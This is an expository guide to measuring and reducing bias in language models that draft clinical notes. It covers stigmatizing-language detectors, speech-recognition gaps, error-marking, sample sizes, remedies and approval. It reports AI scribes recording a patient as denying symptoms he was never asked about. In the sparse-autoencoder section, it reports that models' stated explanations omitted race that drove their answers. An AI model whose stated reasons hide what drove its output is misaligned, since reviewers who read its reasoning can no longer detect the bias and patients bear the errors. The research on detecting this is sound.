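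Experts disagree about which wording is stigmatizing. Zhou and colleagues' list includes "declined," but *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) gives a patient who "declined the procedure" after a discussion of its risks as an example of neutral writing. The next doctor needs to know that a patient turned down a treatment, so a detector should not treat the fact itself as stigmatizing.

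A better detector takes account of the surrounding words. Beach and colleagues had reviewers label 2,337 excerpts for credibility, then trained a small language model on the labels. "He insists he has stopped drinking" counted as doubt, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" did not. The detector was right 92% of the time. The researchers left out quotation marks because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt. A clinician may quote a patient to mock her account of her pain or to preserve words that a psychiatrist needs. If a summarizing model drops the marks around a patient's description of herself as a "junkie," the word reads as the hospital's own insult, so staff should check quotations by hand.

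Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, compared five ways of detecting stigmatizing wording about addiction. The table gives the F1 scores of three of them, averaged over slanted and neutral notes:

| Method | All test notes | Only notes with a suspect term | Notes from another hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
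| Llama 3 8B with guidelines in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The middle column contains cases that depend on context, such as a "junky" cough. The fine-tuned model's score fell at the other hospital system because only 0.72% of the 288,130 notes there contained stigmatizing language. A score of 0.76 is consistent with a detector that finds nearly all of those notes but is right about only a third of the notes it flags. Some of the notes counted as false alarms may really be stigmatizing, though. In the original test, an addiction specialist reviewed 93 of the fine-tuned model's false alarms and judged 10 of them stigmatizing.

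Settings matter as much as the choice of model. Xavier and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a desktop computer and tested it on 3,643 notes. With six examples in the prompt, it caught 94.1% of slanted notes but also flagged 52.6% of neutral ones, including some that described controlled diabetes. Without examples, it caught 15.2% of slanted notes and flagged 1.7% of neutral ones. Chen and colleagues got better results on single sentences that already contained a suspect word. An open-weight model with 32 labeled examples reached an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for a model trained on 3,543 examples. The trained models had larger gaps in accuracy between patient groups, so a hospital should also check its detector's accuracy for each group.

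Staff can run the detector on both the source documents and the draft, then have a clinician confirm each flagged phrase and record whether the model copied it from the source or added it. The model's copying rate is the share of slanted source phrases that reappear in the draft. Staff should also read a random sample of unflagged drafts to find slanted phrases the detector missed.

### Patients whose speech the software mishears

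A note can be unequal without a single slanted word if it is simply less accurate for some patients. When a system works from a recording, errors can enter before the language model receives any text. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports these rates for speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the US:

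| Speech system | White | African American | Yakama (a Native American nation) | Mexican American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |

Amazon's system made fewer errors for its worst-served group than any other system made for its best-served group, so choosing the right product can help everyone. Amazon's system still made nearly twice as many errors for Mexican American speakers as for White speakers.

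These were not medical recordings, but the gap also appears in home care. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home-care visits in which another Amazon system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Running the software locally does not solve the problem. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0, open-source programs that can run locally, also did worse for Black patients in home care.

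The word error rate gives every word the same weight. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) points out that turning "hypertension" into "high tension" counts as two errors, while replacing "amoxicillin" with "ampicillin," a different antibiotic, counts as one. Small words can matter most, as when a patient answers a question about allergies with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh." *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds like these wrong more than 90% of the time.

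Many transcription errors never reach the note. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found 13.9 errors per transcript, of which 19.5% carried over, or fewer than three per note. This may be why some tests of finished notes find little difference between groups. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* found no significant effect of seven English accents on a scribe's errors, but it used only five scenarios, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Recognition was nearly perfect for speakers with cleft palate or vowel disorders but much worse for those with phonological impairment, who swap or drop speech sounds. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, summaries were no worse for any age, background or education group, but they were worse for patients who switched languages during the visit.

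Dialect may also affect note quality. In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), clinicians graded notes from ten scripted visits. Notes from visits in Gronings, a northern Dutch dialect, averaged 3.77 out of 5, against 3.98 for ordinary visits in standard Dutch. That gap is based on two dialect scripts and varied by specialty and system.

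### Interpreters, languages and unusual records

Facts can also change when a visit is interpreted. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues acted out five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. One AI scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes, and the other carried 12. Errors in what the patient said carried over most often, in eight of ten cases for one scribe and all ten for the other. When the interpreter left out a patient's remark that he did not hear well, one scribe wrote that he had no other hearing problems.

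The scribes also recovered some facts from the Spanish, such as a child's wheezing. But when an interpreter left out a question about black stools, both notes recorded that the patient denied having them, although nobody had asked him in Spanish. A doctor who speaks only English would probably not notice, so someone who understands both languages has to check these notes against the recording.

Open-weight models are weaker in some languages even when the text contains no errors. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. In one test, they added a risk factor to a question and then ruled it out, so the answer should not have changed. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.749 in eight widely used languages, including English, French and Arabic, and 0.680 in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. Llama 3.2 3B's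 score fell from 0.648 to 0.540, while the score for GPT-4o-mini, an outside service, fell only from 0.781 to 0.743.

Phi-4-mini was also much worse at admitting uncertainty in some languages, scoring about 91 out of 100 in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 24.5 in the four weakest languages. The test used questions rather than notes and did not include German or Dutch, so hospitals that work in those languages need their own tests. They will find few existing tests to copy. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, 87% of which used only English text.

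Long records, sparse records and rare conditions may cause similar gaps, though the evidence is weaker. A long record is more likely to exceed the prompt limit, which puts patients with several chronic illnesses at a disadvantage. A sparse record gives the model less information, and the model may fill an empty section of the template with unsupported text. Models have also had fewer examples of rare diseases to learn from. A hospital can test for all three gaps by including these groups in its sample.

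### Marking errors by severity

To compare error rates across groups, clinicians need to mark errors in the same way. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that a hospital can adopt. Two doctors check every sentence of the note for hallucinations, then every sentence of the source for omissions. An error is major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settles disagreements.

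The framework divides hallucinations into four types. The examples here are from Engel's case:

| Type | Example | Share of hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A course of steroids that nobody prescribed | 43% |
| Negation | "No change to warfarin," although the doctor cut the dose | 30% |
| Contextual | Details of her warfarin treatment under the plan for her pneumonia | 17% |
| Causality | Pneumonia "due to" a fall, when no doctor linked them | 10% |

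In 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations, doctors found that 1.47% of note sentences contained hallucinations and 3.45% of source sentences had been omitted. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Notes had about 29 sentences each, so even the low hallucination rate per sentence meant 42 hallucinations for every 100 notes. A hospital should count notes with at least one major error, because each note affects one patient.

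The framework then rates each major error by its likely harm and by how often it occurs, with frequency bands such as under 1% ("very low") and 10% to 60% ("medium"). These bands can hide inequality between patient groups, because error rates of 3% and 6% both count as "low" even though the second group faces twice the risk. Hospitals should therefore also compare the rates directly.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells such software. The published rates are not broken down by patient group, and each version of the system wrote only 25 notes. One of the best versions made two major hallucinations and no major omissions. If the hallucinations were in separate notes, 8% of its notes had one, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

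Using a second model as the marker would be cheaper but unreliable. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had several small open-weight models judge the same medical answers. The models' average agreement was 0.118, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.6. Some models reached opposite, statistically significant conclusions about which style of question got a certain kind of advice more often.

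### How many notes to read

Suppose 6% of notes for patients who need an interpreter contain a major error, compared with 3% of other notes. The number of notes to read in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. For these rates,

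n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 745

The hospital therefore needs 745 notes from each group, or 1,490 in total. If it draws them at random and only 5% of its patients need an interpreter, it will get about 75 interpreter notes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, is the observed difference plus or minus

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of notes in each group. If the observed rates are exactly 6% and 3%, the results are:

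| How the hospital samples | Interpreter notes | Other notes | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,490 notes at random | 75 | 1,415 | −2.4 to 8.4 points |
| 1,490 notes, half from each group | 745 | 745 | 0.9 to 5.1 points |
| 10,100 notes at random | 505 | 9,595 | 0.9 to 5.1 points |

The first interval includes zero, so the hospital could not tell a doubled error rate from chance. A random sample would have to be almost seven times larger to match the deliberately balanced one. A hospital with fewer than about 490 interpreter notes would not have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, however many other notes it read. It would have to collect interpreter notes over a longer period or pool them with other hospitals.

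Asgari and colleagues paid reviewers £5 a note. At that price, having two reviewers check each of 1,490 notes would cost about £14,900. Checking a discharge summary against a six-day record takes longer than checking a short consultation, so the cost would be higher.

In a Toronto audit, *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, the language field was correct for only 69% of patients who preferred a language other than English. A hospital that uses this field to choose notes would put many of these patients in the wrong group and make the gap in error rates look smaller than it is. Interpreter bookings are probably a better guide, and staff can ask patients directly. They should take only one note per patient so that the notes are independent.

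When half the sample comes from a small group, the sample's unweighted average no longer matches the hospital's overall error rate. Here the unweighted average would be 4.5%, while the true rate across all patients is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 6% = 3.15%.

Once staff confirm a gap in error rates, they still need to find its cause. Patients who need an interpreter may also be older or have longer records, so staff should compare them with other patients of similar age and record length in the same specialty. If the gap disappears, the remedy may be to change how the system handles long records. If it remains, staff can check the recordings to find out whether the errors came from the interpreter, the speech software or the model.

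## Reducing bias and measuring what each remedy costs

Once a hospital has confirmed that its model writes worse notes about some patients, it should first try remedies it can undo in a day, such as a new prompt, and leave retraining for last. Published research offers little guidance on which remedy works. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 studies from 2021 to 2024. It counts 22 that found bias, although its table describes four as finding little or none. Only seven studies tried a remedy. Four changed the prompt, and three applied a correction to a small, older model. Six of the seven reported less bias.

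None of the seven studies measured the effect on drafted clinical notes. They used other material, such as invented teaching cases, legal text and emotion prediction tasks. Omar and colleagues also warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Only eight of the 24 studies met every quality criterion that applied to them.

### Another model, other settings, another prompt

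Switching models can reduce bias in notes. In Rickman's comparison, Gemma's summaries differed by gender and Llama 3's did not. But a model that does well on one task may do badly on another. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) tested four open-weight models on short invented cases, varying the patient's race and gender. Meditron, a medical model, reacted most strongly in questions about pain treatment, but its answers on referrals and scans varied by less than 2 percentage points. Another medical model, OpenBioLLM, varied by more than 15 points on six of ten questions about scans, and by 35 points on one of them. The general models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 varied by more than 15 points on only two of the ten.

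A hospital should therefore not assume that a medical model is fairer. *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang and colleagues' study of slanted wording, also shows that the ranking of models depends on the measure. Gemini's stated attitude to the patient worsened most and Claude's least, while Qwen and DeepSeek changed their treatment decisions most.

A hospital that switches models has to repeat its tests for omissions, private details and noise on the new one. Published audits are a weak substitute because, as Young and Matthews point out, most of them tested outside services with no fixed version, and the providers may have changed the models since.

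Many models have a setting that makes them write out more reasoning before they answer. Huang and colleagues raised this setting for the most biased model in each of their four conditions. The bias shrank but did not disappear, and the benefit faded as the cases contained more slanted phrases. For Gemini on the cirrhosis case, almost no benefit remained when the number of slanted phrases was highest. Longer reasoning also slows every draft.

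Adding a sentence to the prompt is a remedy that takes almost no effort. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, asked two small Gemma 2 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse. Most of the cases came from real hospital stays in Boston, and the researchers labeled each patient first as Black and then as White. The models' leaning toward "yes" differed by race in all five tests. Adding "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" significantly reduced the difference in four. In the cocaine test, the model overcorrected and leaned markedly toward "yes" for White patients. A hospital that adds such a sentence therefore has to check for bias in both directions.

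### Requiring the same facts in every note

Inclusion bias arises because the model selects what to leave out. A prompt can limit this by requiring every discharge summary to cover a fixed list of topics, such as diagnoses, medication changes, mobility, help at home and follow-up. With mobility on the list, the summary would have to mention the stairs whether the patient was named Maria or Mario Engel. The prompt should also require diagnoses in the record's own words, so that "heart failure" does not become "heart problems" for one group.

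This remedy suits the problem well, but none of the studies cited here measured its effect on bias. The model may fill an empty heading with unsupported text, so the prompt should allow "not recorded," and staff should check how often that phrase is wrong. The model still chooses which facts outside the list to include, and a long list leaves less room for them. A heading such as "social situation" may also lead the model to include private details about relatives. Clinicians have to agree on the list for each specialty, which may take longer than writing the prompt.

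### Hiding the trait from the model

If the model never receives the patient's sex, race or name, those details cannot directly affect its draft. Software replaces the name with "the patient" and the pronouns with neutral ones before the record reaches the model, then restores the originals in the draft.

Clinical notes contain clues to a patient's race even when they don't state it. Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace examined mentioned race, yet a single internal signal in the larger Gemma model separated Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.72. Removing only the race field hides even less, because names and locations can also reveal race. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Google's Gemini identified 81.7% of Black voters in Florida from their full names and locations, compared with 48.8% for an older method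 based on surnames.

Hiding a trait can also remove information that the note needs. Without the patient's sex, a model can't tell whether a hemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL is low. Neutral pronouns can be ambiguous in a record like Engel's, where "they need help with tablets" could refer to her or to her daughter. A hospital might therefore hide the name and race for most notes but keep the sex and age, and let clinicians decide when race or ancestry matters.

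The paired-record test can't check this remedy. If the software hides every difference between Maria's record and Mario's, the two prompts are identical, so the test will find no bias even if the model still reacts to clues in real women's records. The hospital has to compare error rates among its real patients instead.

### A second pass over the draft

A second pass can look for missing facts or slanted wording. Fox and colleagues tested a fact-by-fact check for missing facts, and it flagged about a quarter of the notes that had omissions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that heart failure is missing only from the woman's summary in 48 of 600 pairs and only from the man's in 27. Catching a quarter of these omissions for each sex would reduce the counts to about 36 and 20. The gap would fall from 21 pairs to 16, but the diagnosis would still be missing from women's summaries almost twice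 as often as from men's.

To reduce the effect of slanted wording, Huang and colleagues had each model rewrite the case in neutral language before making a decision. Their prompt, refined with clinical experts, defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep every clinical fact and add nothing. This rewriting step worked less well than letting the model reason for longer. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize slanted wording even though it influences them.

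The researchers used the same model for both steps because they considered a separate one impractical. But a hospital with its own server can run a small specialized detector alongside the drafting model. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained one with 345 million parameters on excerpts from delivery notes at Mount Sinai in New York. It reached an F1 of 0.96, better than much larger models given only instructions, but its score fell by 44% on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. A hospital would need clinicians to label excerpts from its own notes. For this study, three clinicians labeled nearly 1,300.

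Neutral rewriting can also erase a finding. Huang and colleagues pair "poor effort with range of motion testing" with a neutral version in which discomfort limits the test. The neutral version is kinder, but it gives a cause that the examiner may not have observed. In a better pair, a patient who was "noncompliant" because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy becomes one who could not take his diuretics consistently because he had difficulty getting there. This version keeps both the missed doses and the reason for them. It is safer to highlight the phrase, suggest a replacement and let the doctor decide.

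### Fine-tuning on swapped examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Poulain and colleagues propose a method in which a second model, the teacher, answers a medical question that does not mention race or gender. The teacher then inserts a randomly chosen race or gender into the question, and the hospital's model answers this version twice. Software picks the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's, and training makes the hospital's model more likely to give answers like it. Training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the computation required.

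The researchers report that this significantly reduced bias, but they tested it on short cases with brief answers. The measure of closeness is less reliable for notes, because it can score two summaries as nearly identical even if one lacks a diagnosis. The model can also pick up the teacher's biases. As in the paired-record test, clinicians first have to remove cases such as pregnancy.

Giving the model equal numbers of notes about each group may not be enough to remove bias. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) attributes most of the biased associations in an older model trained on hospital notes to the model amplifying patterns, and few to the notes themselves.

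Fine-tuning on real notes also creates a privacy risk, which swapped examples increase. If the hospital adds a Mario version of each of Engel's notes, the line about her daughter appears 36 times in training instead of 18. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so invented records are a better source of swapped examples.

### Adjusting the model's internal signals

A model produces thousands of numbers at each step as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that translates these numbers into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. They can then switch it off or turn it up and see how the output changes.

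Ahsan and Wallace used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 to look for features that predict a patient's race. The strongest predictor responded to "African American," but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. To test whether this feature affected the output, they turned it up while the model read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients changed the share by at most 9 points.

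None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. Staff who read a model's reasoning to check for bias could therefore miss it entirely.

Switching the feature off helped with a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | No remedy | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
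| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

When the models answered questions about a specific case, switching off all the race-related features the researchers had found left the racial gap unchanged in three of five tests and slightly smaller in the other two. The one-sentence instruction reduced the gap in four. The researchers suggest that, in longer records, race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical information. Removing more of it could also remove medical knowledge.

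*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) also reports that changing only a model's internal signal for gender moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places in the model's list of possible diagnoses. Changing the signal for race moved it by 0.08 places. Each result comes from a single teaching case. For now, a hospital can use these tools to investigate a bias but should not rely on them to remove one.

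### What a hospital needs for each remedy

| Remedy | Tested on | Open weights needed? | What a hospital may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Drafted summaries, invented cases | No | Staff time to repeat every test |
| Settings and prompts | Questions about real hospital stays, invented cases | No | Little |
| Required facts | No bias test in the studies cited here | No | Agreement among clinicians |
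| Hiding the trait | No test of the remedy itself, only of the clues that remain | No | Software that handles every document type |
| Neutral rewriting | Invented cases | No | Labeled excerpts for a detector |
| Fine-tuning on swapped examples | Invented cases | Usually | Checked examples, processors, training expertise |
| Internal signals | Questions about real hospital stays, invented cases | Yes | An autoencoder for its model, and someone who can use it |

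Only the comparison of models measured bias in summaries written by a model. The questions about real hospital stays are the next best evidence because the model had to read clinical text, but it answered only "yes" or "no."

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an outside service, but the hospital then has to send them its examples. Access to a model's internal signals generally requires its parameters. Even for an open-weight model, there may be no published autoencoder. Existing labels for an autoencoder's features may also be misleading in medicine. For example, Ahsan and Wallace found a feature labeled as vehicle maintenance that responded to heart valve replacements.

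### Where privacy and fairness pull apart

#### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model, and that limit can affect some patients more than others. In *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) trained two medical models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, with and without differential privacy. The private versions had an ε just under 10, which is weak protection.

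| | GatorTron, ordinary → private | Meditron, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|
| F1, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 73.6 → 27.2 | 67.3 → 30.8 |
| Gap between men and women in the share of codes found | 0.0 → 3.4 points | 0.4 → 3.6 points |

The effect on gaps between ethnic groups depended on the model.

The cap on each record's influence is one cause of bias. Records from small groups often call for larger changes to the model because it has learned less about such patients, so the cap tends to remove more of their effect. With a cap of 1, a typical record that would change the model by 0.8 keeps its full effect, while an unusual one that would change it by 4 loses three-quarters of its effect. The software then adds the same noise for everyone.

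*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) replaces the hard cap with a gradual one and adjusts it during training. In the example, the two records would have effects of about 0.68 and 0.98, so the unusual one counts 1.44 times as much as the typical one instead of 1.25 times. At an ε of 8, it reduced gaps between groups in prediction error by up to 87% compared with standard private training, and had the smallest gap in seven of nine comparisons. Accuracy fell by at most 1% compared with private training that uses an adjustable hard cap. One of the three datasets was clinical text, but the task was predicting length of stay, so the effect on drafted notes is unknown.

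Privacy protection also reduces accuracy more for less common diagnoses. Dufour and Duncan found that a model trained on privately generated notes had an F1 of 0.59 for the most common diagnosis and 0.23 for the tenth most common, compared with 0.73 and 0.53 without privacy protection. *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024) also reports wider gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models learn from privately generated text, but little difference by gender. However, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, concludes that the effect depends heavily on context and that most studies test only one level of privacy.

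Differential privacy may also protect small groups less well. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell that records from an unusual subgroup had been in the training data. Differential privacy lowered the attack's average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.59, but the attack still did better than chance at every setting. In one set of clinical records without differential privacy, patients with at least eight additional illnesses were easier to detect than those the researchers had picked as outliers (AUROC 0.77 against 0.64). A hospital that trains privately should therefore report both accuracy and leakage for its small groups.

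#### Names that de-identification tools miss

De-identification tools also protect some groups better than others. Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, inserted names from 16 sets into 100 discharge records and ran nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all missed more Black and Asian names than White and Hispanic ones. On average, the nine tools recognized rare White names better than more common Asian names. Names that are also English words were especially hard to detect, and "An" was the hardest.

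One rule-based tool, Philter, had no racial gap but performed poorly for every group. It missed a fifth of all names, and more than three-quarters of what it removed as names were not names.

Newer tools have the same weakness with other identifiers. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, replaced the names, addresses and phone numbers in English-language notes with ones typical of speakers of other languages. The table gives the share of identifiers each tool found. The first three had trained on US-style identifiers, and the last received only instructions:

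| Tool | US | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 75% | 2,048 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99% | 87% | 84% | 97% | 87% | 97% | 2,446 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 90% | 78% | 423 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 10 |

The largest model performed most evenly across groups, but about a quarter of what it removed was not an identifier. It would need almost three minutes to process a 1,600-word note that BERT finishes in under a second. Results differed little between men's and women's names.

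Varied training examples fix much of this. After Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on identifiers from all these languages, it found at least 99.8% of the identifiers in each language. When they left one language out of the training, three retrained small models still found at least 95% of its identifiers. The identifiers were artificial and came from fixed lists, so real names may be harder to find. Xiao and colleagues got similar results by training NeuroNER on clinical notes with diverse names. The share of names it found rose from 95.3% to 97.8%, and its racial gap fell by more than half. Training it only on popular names made both worse.

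These gaps matter most to a hospital that sends de-identified notes to an outside service or trains a model on them, because the patients whose names remain in the notes are the most exposed. Before doing either, staff should insert names typical of the hospital's own patients into test notes and count how many names de-identification misses for each group.

### Retesting on records the remedy has not met

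A remedy nearly always looks better on the records that staff used to develop it. Suppose Engel's hospital adds a required list of diagnoses to its prompt because heart failure was missing more often from women's summaries. Staff try five versions on the 600 pairs they already have and keep the best. They then run the old and new prompts on 1,500 new pairs from other patients:

| Heart failure missing from | 600 tuning pairs, new prompt | 1,500 new pairs, old prompt | 1,500 new pairs, new prompt |
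|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's note only | 24 | 120 | 66 |
| The man's note only | 23 | 68 | 54 |
| Both notes | 22 | 90 | 60 |
| Gap between women and men | 0.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.8 points |
| McNemar p-value | about 0.88 | about 0.0002 | about 0.27 |

The old prompt's result confirms the bias that the first 600 pairs only suggested. The new prompt reduces it, but the remaining gap (12 pairs in 1,500) is nearly five times the gap in the tuning pairs (1 in 600). Picking the best of five versions partly favors versions that scored well by chance, and that advantage does not carry over to new records.

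Women may still lose the diagnosis noticeably more often despite the p-value of 0.27, because the 95% interval for the remaining gap is (12 ± 1.96 × √120) ÷ 1,500, or −0.6 to 2.2 points. To test whether the new prompt helped, staff should compare the two gaps directly. They differ by 52 − 12 = 40 pairs. If the two prompts' errors are unrelated, the interval for that difference is roughly 40 ± 1.96 × √(188 + 120), or 6 to 74 pairs. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

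With the new prompt, the number of notes missing the heart failure diagnosis fell from 210 to 126 for women and from 158 to 114 for men. Both groups gained, but the gap would also have closed if the prompt had dropped the diagnosis from more men's notes.

Staff also have to check whether the new prompt made anything worse. Suppose clinicians read 300 notes from each prompt and find an unsupported statement in 12 of the old notes (4%) and 21 of the new ones (7%). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the new prompt could do no harm or could more than double the number of faulty notes. By the sample-size formula for error rates, they would need to read about 900 notes per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 7%. The hospital should also repeat its tests for relatives' private details and for bias by age and ethnicity, since a change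 that helps women may harm another group.

Drafting the 6,000 notes for the paired comparison would take about a day and a half at 22 seconds each, but records not yet used for tuning or testing are scarce. Each patient's notes should all go into either the tuning set or the test set, and the test set should include wards that the tuning set does not. The bias detector that Landi and colleagues built did well on held-out notes from its own hospital, and they found its weakness only when they tested it on another hospital's notes. If staff revise the prompt after reading the results from the 1,500 pairs, those pairs become tuning records, and the next test needs new ones.

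## Approving the system and monitoring it in use

The server at Maria Engel's hospital has passed its tests, and a new prompt has narrowed the gap between women's and men's summaries, but that prompt may add unsupported statements. Someone has to decide whether the system is good enough for real patients, and someone has to keep checking it once it is in use.

### Who has to agree

University Hospital Bonn needed five approvals before staff could enter identifiable patient data into its locally run model. Nowak and colleagues defined the model's purpose as helping radiologists with text, without making autonomous clinical decisions.

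| Approver | What it required or contributed |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding and the formal basis for running the system on clinical infrastructure |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of the architecture, data flows and safeguards, and deletion of chats after at most 30 days |
| Information security officer | A live audit, and a separate document on software, access controls and security measures |
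| Works council | No usage statistics for monitoring employees, and no obligation to use the system |
| Compliance department | A course on AI before anyone gets access, human oversight, and information about AI-generated content |

To enforce the course requirement, the chat program lets only accounts in a certain staff directory group log in, and IT adds people to that group when they finish the course. The works council, which represents employees, set a condition that also affects how the hospital can monitor the system later.

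Nobody on this list is responsible for clinical quality or bias, and Nowak and colleagues report no bias test. A hospital that drafts discharge summaries should add a patient safety lead who reviews the error counts and paired-record test results and can refuse approval.

### What one week with 22 radiologists can show

In Bonn's pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, used DeepSeek-R1 with ten ready-made prompts. Afterwards they reported whether they had seen a critical error, meaning a hallucination, omission or incorrect statement that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it. The last column gives the highest share of users who might meet such an error in a week, given the result (the upper 95% bound):

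| Task | Users | Saw a critical error | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a conclusion from findings | 16 | 3 | 42% |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 2 | 31% |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 | 43% |
| Restructuring a CT report | 5 | 1 | 66% |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Applying guidelines | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 | 35% |
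| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| Writing emails | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| Translating | 2 | 0 | 78% |

Seven radiologists wrote follow-up reports, and none saw a critical error. If each had a 35% chance of seeing one, the chance that all seven saw none would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%. The result is therefore consistent with a system that shows a critical error to about one user in three.

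Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it drafts new content. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. Three of 16 users saw errors in conclusions, and none of 13 saw any in grammar corrections. If the three reports were distributed at random among those 29, all three would concern conclusions about 15% of the time. The radiologists also reported only the errors they noticed, and no independent panel checked the output.

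Writing a discharge summary falls between the two kinds of task, because the facts come from the record but the model chooses which ones to keep. A hospital can't assume that a model will write these summaries as well as it corrects grammar.

### Legal duties in December 2026

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, support for staff training | In force, in a softer form since July 2026 |
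| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in listed fields | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| US nondiscrimination rule on tools that support care decisions | In force |
| US transparency rule for predictive tools in certified record software | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes | Published in April 2025; guidance, not a statute |

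#### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, an organization that uses an AI system is a deployer, and one that develops it is a provider. Bonn's compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer, which is debatable because Bonn assembled its system itself. An organization that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use can also be a provider. The distinction already matters because providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, with an exception for standard editing help. For certain systems on the market before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

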